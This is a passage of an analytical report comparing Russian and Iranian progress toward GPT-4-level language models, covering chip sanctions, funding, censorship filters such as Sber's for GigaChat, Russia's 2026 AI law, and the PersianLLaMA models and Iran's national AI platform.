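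Emigration made catching up harder. Thousands of IT workers left Russia to avoid mobilisation. One of The Bell's sources knew of several people with important positions in Yandex's language-model team who had gone to work abroad, some at OpenAI. Nobody has measured how much this delayed Russia's progress. Enough engineers stayed for Sber to train a competitive model by 2025, so the loss probably hurt Russia's chances of inventing new methods more than its ability to apply published ones.

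Dubow's argument about text is less convincing, because Russian developers also train on other languages. He says that Russian makes up only about 5% of online data, and that a model trained on the Russian internet would be as far behind as the models of 2019 were behind GPT-3. But the GigaChat team reports that the web data for one of Sber's open models was 64% English and 26% Russian. The Russian share alone is more than a trillion tokens, several times YaLM's entire training run. The shortage of Russian text is a bigger problem for Putin's aim of escaping Western influence, since a model trained mostly on English is likely to reflect some of the outlook of English-language media.

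The cost of capital has probably mattered more over time. Babushkin expected the gap to widen because developers need large investments and high interest rates had made capital expensive. Dubow cites a 2024 Chinese index in which AI funding in China was 239 times Russia's, and US funding was more than 600 times Russia's. With so much less funding, even a Russian company that can get chips has to choose its experiments carefully.

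### What Russian chatbots won't discuss

Russian chatbots can't discuss the war in Ukraine, LGBT rights or criticism of Putin, according to The Bell. Dubow found in 2023 that Alice and GigaChat refused to say what had caused the "Special Military Operation", Russia's official name for the war. They also refused to answer the seemingly harmless question "What is Russia doing to promote AI research?"

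Sber uses a separate model to censor GigaChat. The Bell says this model is so strict that GigaChat is "simply unusable", which must be an exaggeration, since companies use it. The GigaChat team confirms that GigaChat's programming interface includes a "censorship filter", which it describes as a safeguard against misuses, including censorship.

A separate filter weakens one of Dubow's arguments. He reasoned that a model's answers vary unpredictably, so developers have to remove anything that could lead to a politically sensitive answer. But Sber's filter, like the one DeepSeek seems to use, can block such an answer without any change to the main model.

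Russia had no counterpart to China's filing system in 2023, and the legal pressure came from general laws against speech the state dislikes. A Russian company could therefore launch sooner, but it had to guess where the limits were. It also had less reason to avoid excessive refusals, which China's test penalises. That may help explain why Alice and GigaChat refused a harmless question about AI research.

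Russia passed its first AI law only in July 2026. It covers models with more than a billion parameters and creates two categories, "sovereign" and "national". According to the law firm Pepeliaev Group, the developer must be under Russian control, process requests in Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and obtain confirmation that the model complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The government can require that only such models be used in certain settings, such as its own information systems, Interfax (2026) reports.

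The law took effect on 1 September, but the government still had to decide how to grant either status, according to the Association of European Businesses' *Russia adopted its first AI law*. The law serves more to favour domestic suppliers than to license every chatbot. Officials had considered broader controls, but a June rewrite dropped compulsory labelling and shifted the focus to supporting large Russian developers, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026). Foreign chatbots may face stricter treatment, since Russia proposed in March to restrict ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in the name of traditional values, according to Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security* (2026).

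Censorship probably did little to delay a Russian GPT-4. Sber didn't have to wait for approval to release GigaChat to testers, and did so less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. GigaChat's filter didn't stop GigaChat 2 MAX from scoring well two years later. But no Russian company could have completed a training run of GPT-4's size in 2023 without thousands more chips, even if its chatbot had been free to discuss the war. Sber's executives also blame the chip shortage. They could hardly blame censorship in public, but Babushkin, speaking to an independent outlet, gave money as the reason the gap would grow.

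### Russian models in 2026

Sber's flagship in 2026, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, is an open-weight model with 432 billion parameters, of which it uses 28 billion at a time. Sber reports an average score of 60.1 over 15 tests, almost level with 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2, which was no longer the Chinese company's newest model. GigaChat did better on the MERA benchmark, by 67.3 to 61.7, but got less than half of DeepSeek's score on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests whether a model can carry out computer tasks by typing commands.

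Herman Gref, Sber's chief executive, said in 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and that he feared the lag would persist. He said that the developer who can run the most experiments in parallel now wins, and that this takes computing power (Говорит Москва's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ*). In October, Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI at Sber, also put the lag behind China at about six months, and put the lag behind the best American models at about 12. He said the main cause was access to chips, but that following others let Sber spend far less (Фещук (2026), in *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*).

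These estimates fit Sber's own test results reasonably well, but both men have a product to promote. The estimates may also reflect ordinary chatbots more than the latest systems. In 2025 the GigaChat team acknowledged that its models lacked the advanced reasoning of DeepSeek's R1.

Other Russian developers start from foreign open-weight models and train them further on Russian text. The GigaChat team lists T-Pro, from the Russian bank T-Bank, among these adapted models. T-Bank (2024) claimed that T-Pro was the best open model of its size in Russian. The approach is attractive because an adapted model can compete with one trained from scratch. In the MERA results, T-Bank's smaller model, T-lite, scored slightly higher than GigaChat 2, the smallest of Sber's second-generation models, which Sber says it trained from scratch.

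bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) goes further and says that almost all of Russia's major AI systems rest on foreign models. That conflicts with Sber's account of GigaChat. Sber has borrowed ideas from DeepSeek's published designs, but this is different from reusing DeepSeek's parameters, and it has released intermediate versions from GigaChat 3.5's training that outsiders can examine.

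The 2026 law allows both approaches. A "sovereign" model may contain only Russian components, while a "national" model may include open foreign ones, according to a report in the government newspaper (Гончарук, 2026, *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ*).

Many Russian businesses use Chinese models. Customers of the cloud provider MTS Web Services used 400 billion tokens from these models in the first half of 2026, 11 times as many as in all of 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026). Even on Yandex's developer platform, Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's open-weight models together accounted for about 42% of usage.

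## Iran: Persian-language models under sanctions

Iran was much further from GPT-4 in 2023 than Russia was. A university team with two borrowed chips built the best-documented Iranian model of that year, and the better version of the model was adapted from Meta's Llama 2. Sanctions and a lack of money explain most of the gap. Iran censors the internet heavily, but there is almost no evidence that censorship held back its model developers.

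### PersianLLaMA

In December 2023, *PersianLLaMA* (Abbasi, Ghafouri et al., 2023) presented what its team called the first large language model for Persian. Earlier Persian models were mostly small ones for classifying text, such as ParsBERT (2020), which had 110 million parameters. The PersianLLaMA team worked at Iran University of Science and Technology and at Imam Hossein University, which has links to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. They had no outside funding, and a data-mining company lent them the chips.

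The team built two versions. For one, it used the design of Llama 2 but none of Meta's parameters. It trained 7 billion parameters from scratch on Persian web pages and the Persian Wikipedia, about 9.2 billion tokens in all, which took 12 days on two of Nvidia's A100 chips. Going through that text once requires about this much computation:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (9.2 × 10^9) ≈ 3.9 × 10^20 operations

That is about 1/50,000 of the estimate for GPT-4 and less than 1/400 of what Yandex used for YaLM 100B. The true figure can't be much higher, because two A100s at their theoretical top speed could perform only about 6.5 × 10^20 operations in 12 days. At this run's pace, the two chips would have needed nearly 1,800 years to match GPT-4's training.

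For the other version, the team adapted Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 using low-rank adaptation. The original network multiplies its input by a large grid of numbers, W. The adapted one multiplies it by W + BA, where B and A are much thinner grids. Training changes only B and A, which takes far less memory and time than changing W. The team also added Persian word fragments to the model's vocabulary, then trained 533 million parameters, about 4% of the total, on the Persian Wikipedia for 70 hours on a single A100.

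The adapted version did much better. GPT-3.5 graded the written answers, and the other tests had reference answers:

| Test | Trained from scratch | Adapted from Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (out of 10) | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| Conversation (out of 10) | 4.2 | 8.1 |
| Recognising emotions (out of 100) | 42.1 | 65.0 |
| Sorting news by topic (out of 100) | 14.2 | 82.4 |
| Answering factual questions (out of 100) | 2.8 | 8.3 |

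Its training had used a fiftieth of the Persian text and about an eighth of the chip time. It was also nearly twice as large, which explains some of the difference, but the main reason is probably that Meta had already trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, that training took about 1.6 × 10^23 operations for the 13-billion-parameter model, 400 times as many as the Iranian team used to train its own model from scratch.

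Adapting a model this way is poor evidence that a country could train a frontier model, because most of the adapted model's ability comes from training that someone else paid for. Llama 2 was much weaker than GPT-4, and 70 hours of training on Wikipedia could improve its Persian but not close that gap.

The results also need some caution because the team compared its models with older, mostly smaller ones, and not with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. For each of the six models, the scores on two further question-answering tests are identical, so at least one set of results is probably a mistake.

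### What GPT-4 could do in Persian

A study mostly by researchers at the University of Tehran gives a better idea of what an Iranian developer would have had to match. Abaskohi, Baruni and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Persian*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and OpenChat-3.5, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. For most tasks they used 200 examples and compared the results with those of a smaller model fine-tuned for that task alone. They gave instructions in English and in Persian, with no worked examples, one or three. These are each model's best scores out of 100:

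| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | OpenChat-3.5 | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of comments about food | 80.4 | 90.6 | 48.5 | 89.1 |
| Recognising emotions | 58.9 | 62.1 | 46.4 | 69.9 |
| Finding names in text | 62.5 | 71.2 | 60.6 | 98.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 64.4 | 68.7 | 61.3 | 69.1 |
| Mathematics and logic | 45.0 | 72.5 | 30.0 | 39.5 |
| Common knowledge | 44.5 | 63.5 | 36.0 | 25.0 |
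| Persian literature | 31.0 | 48.5 | 27.5 | 33.5 |

GPT-4's advantage was largest in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Its 27-point lead over GPT-3.5 in mathematics and logic is too large to be due to chance, because the margin of error with 200 questions is about six points either way. Its narrow lead over the specialised model in judging comments about food could easily be due to chance.

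GPT-4 still had clear weaknesses in Persian. It got fewer than half of the literature questions right, and only 74% of primary-school mathematics questions with two choices each. Its best score in mathematics and logic fell from 72.5% to 64.5% when the instructions were in Persian instead of English. An Iranian developer with good data might therefore have beaten GPT-4 on Persian literature long before matching it on other tasks, much as Baidu did better in Chinese than in English.

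Abaskohi and colleagues did not test PersianLLaMA, but their study and the PersianLLaMA paper both tested emotion recognition on the same collection of texts. The adapted PersianLLaMA scored 65.0 and GPT-4 scored 62.1. This does not mean that Iran had matched GPT-4, because PersianLLaMA had trained on thousands of examples from that collection, while GPT-4 saw at most three for each emotion, and a version of the much smaller ParsBERT beat them both. PersianLLaMA was very probably well below even GPT-3.5 in general ability, but no broad test of both models exists to show by how much.

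### Chips, electricity and money

Abbasi and colleagues blamed their difficulties on weak hardware and a shortage of Persian text. Hardware limited them more. They settled on 7 billion parameters because they lacked the chips for a larger model, and two A100s could barely process the text they already had.

A model trained only on Persian would face a text shortage. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the 9 billion tokens in the Persian web collection would be enough for a model of only about 450 million parameters. But Sber dealt with a similar problem by training largely on English, and an Iranian developer with enough chips could do the same.

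US sanctions prevent Nvidia from selling to Iranian companies. Iranian buyers have paid three times the global price for chips on grey markets, according to The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips*, published in December 2025. Unlike Chinese developers in 2023, Iranian developers can't openly rent chips through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which block Iranian users from their cloud services.

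At three times The Bell's price of $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, a 2,048-chip cluster like DeepSeek's would cost roughly $180 million to $250 million. Recorded Future's *Iran’s AI Ambitions* (2025), an assessment by an American security company, cites an Iranian allocation of some $100 million for AI development in the year from March 2024. At that rate, one cluster would have used up about two years of funding, if anyone could have smuggled in so many matching chips. The comparison is loose, because Iranian budget figures in dollars often don't reflect real exchange rates.

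Even with the chips, a developer would need steady electricity for months. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told The National that Iran has plenty of oil and gas but not the stable power, modern grid or cooling that large data centres require. Young AI specialists have also been leaving the country.

Iran has a strong academic base. In one ranking that Recorded Future cites, its three leading AI universities equal or surpass Russia's in publications and citations. Yet Russia's Sber and Yandex built far more capable models. The most likely explanation is that Russia had large technology companies that could pay for chips and had bought some before the invasion of Ukraine, while Iran had no comparable private AI industry.

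### The government's plans

In November 2021 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, urged the country to become one of the world's top ten in AI. Officials drew up a plan to get there by 2032, with $8 billion of investment and 600,000 trained experts. Little of this existed in 2023. A study in an Iranian policy journal that July found that the country's AI ecosystem had "not yet taken shape in the true sense". President Ebrahim Raisi did not order the creation of a national AI centre until 3 December, according to Recorded Future.

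The government's main project is a national AI platform, developed with Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. MEA Tech Watch's *Iran Unveils Prototype of National AI Platform to Counter Technological Challenges* dates its start to October 2023. But Biometric Update's *Iran rolls out AI platform prototype amid facial recognition surveillance accusations*, published in March 2025, says work began in "October last year", which means 2024. The later date is more likely, since Raisi had not yet ordered the national centre in October 2023. If it is right, the project did not yet exist in 2023.

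Iranian officials showed a prototype of a national AI platform on 15 March 2025. Vice-President Hossein Afshin said that Iran had "already obtained this technology" and that sanctions could no longer take it away. Another official said the platform used no foreign company's programming interface and would keep working if Iran was cut off from the global internet, according to Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025). The Iranian government agency CISTC credited a "robust" collection of graphics chips for the platform in *Iran embarks on AI development with national open-source platform*.

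Even if these claims are true, the achievement could be modest. The developers used open-source technology, and a foreign open-weight model would also run without a foreign interface or an internet connection. Reports of the ceremony give no number of chips, model size or test score. Afshin also announced a separate plan for a large Persian language model, which suggests that the government did not yet have a satisfactory one. Hossein Asadi, Sharif's representative on the project, admitted at the unveiling that Iran compared badly with its neighbours in AI.

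Outside assessments were similarly unfavourable. Recorded Future judged that isolation and government control had "almost certainly" hindered Iran's AI development. It described many official bodies with overlapping duties, and a national AI organisation that opened in July 2024 and was reportedly at risk of closure eight months later. Recorded Future sells warnings about threats from countries such as Iran, so it has little reason to understate Iran's abilities.

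In December 2024 Afshin had also promised that Iran would have its first data centre built around graphics chips in 2025. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, noted that he gave no details and that it was unclear which chips Iran could obtain. If the official account of the prototype is right, Iran evidently had some graphics-chip hardware by March 2025, but it is unclear whether this was the promised data centre or how large it was.

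The schedule called for a public test version of the platform in September 2025 and a final release in March 2026. Afshin separately hoped to have a "stable and practical version" of a national AI assistant by mid-March, according to CISTC's *Iran to launch stable version of national AI Assistant by mid-March*. The United States and Israel began air strikes on 28 February, before either was due.

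On 6 April 2026, a strike hit Sharif's computing centre. Sharif University of Technology (2026) said the strike destroyed servers and decades of research data. The data centre supported the national AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). Israel said it was attacking military infrastructure inside universities. In Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026), a Sharif professor called the university "a purely academic institution" and said all its web services were down. Several governments had earlier sanctioned Sharif over military and missile work.

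There is no good public evidence that the finished platform reached ordinary users, or about how much of it survived the strike. Internet blackouts during the war make this harder to establish.

Iranian companies have kept adapting foreign models. Part AI, one of the more active developers, has published Persian versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. In November 2024, Part AI and Amirkabir University launched a ranking of 25 open models by their performance on Persian tasks. Alireza Karami, a specialist in industrial AI, told The National that Iranian models were impressive but small, and needed far more computing power to compete with GPT.

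### Using models without building them

Iran's government uses AI despite the country's weakness as a developer. Iranian groups have used American chatbots, including ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, in influence campaigns and cyber operations, according to Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026). The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* describes Iran and its allies using open-weight models for propaganda, repression and warfare.

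These tools helped Iranian operators work faster and in more languages. Recorded Future found the clearest benefit in propaganda, where AI let them produce far more material. It concluded that AI sped up what Iran was already doing but did not create new abilities, and that Iran's resilience did not depend on having the most advanced AI. Some of the evidence is indirect, because investigators often infer AI use from traces in the finished product. Nobody has independently confirmed that Iran used AI on the battlefield.

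Iran was therefore a poor example of a rival that would catch up during a pause. Six more months would not have brought it noticeably closer to training its own GPT-4. But a pause on training larger models would not have stopped Iranian groups from using existing ones.

### Censorship and Iranian AI

Little is known about what Iran requires of a chatbot, and there is no sign that it had anything like China's filing system in 2023. Abbasi and colleagues did nothing to keep PersianLLaMA from producing offensive or harmful text, and listed this as a shortcoming. Content rules evidently did not burden that project, though a company launching a public chatbot might have been more careful.

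The clearest case of ideological control was bureaucratic. The Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution, which answers only to the supreme leader, had to approve the national AI organisation before it could open. Officials reviewed the organisation's statutes and 18,000 supporting documents to make sure the project was not "tainted by Western influence", according to Recorded Future. This must have taken time, but the council approved the organisation in June 2024, so the review can't explain why Iran had no competitive model in 2023.

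Censorship may have influenced what the government chose to build. A platform that works without the global internet protects Iran against sanctions and would also let people keep using AI when the government cuts their connection. Officials have stressed protection against sanctions and disruption, and there is no direct evidence that they also had censorship in mind.

The evidence that a shortage of resources held back Iranian models is much stronger than the evidence that content rules did. No Iranian developer in these accounts blames the rules, although developers in Iran may not feel free to do so.

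Internet restrictions could do more harm in future. Iranian developers depend on downloading foreign models and research, and a draft bill presented to lawmakers in 2026 would further limit internet access, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill*.
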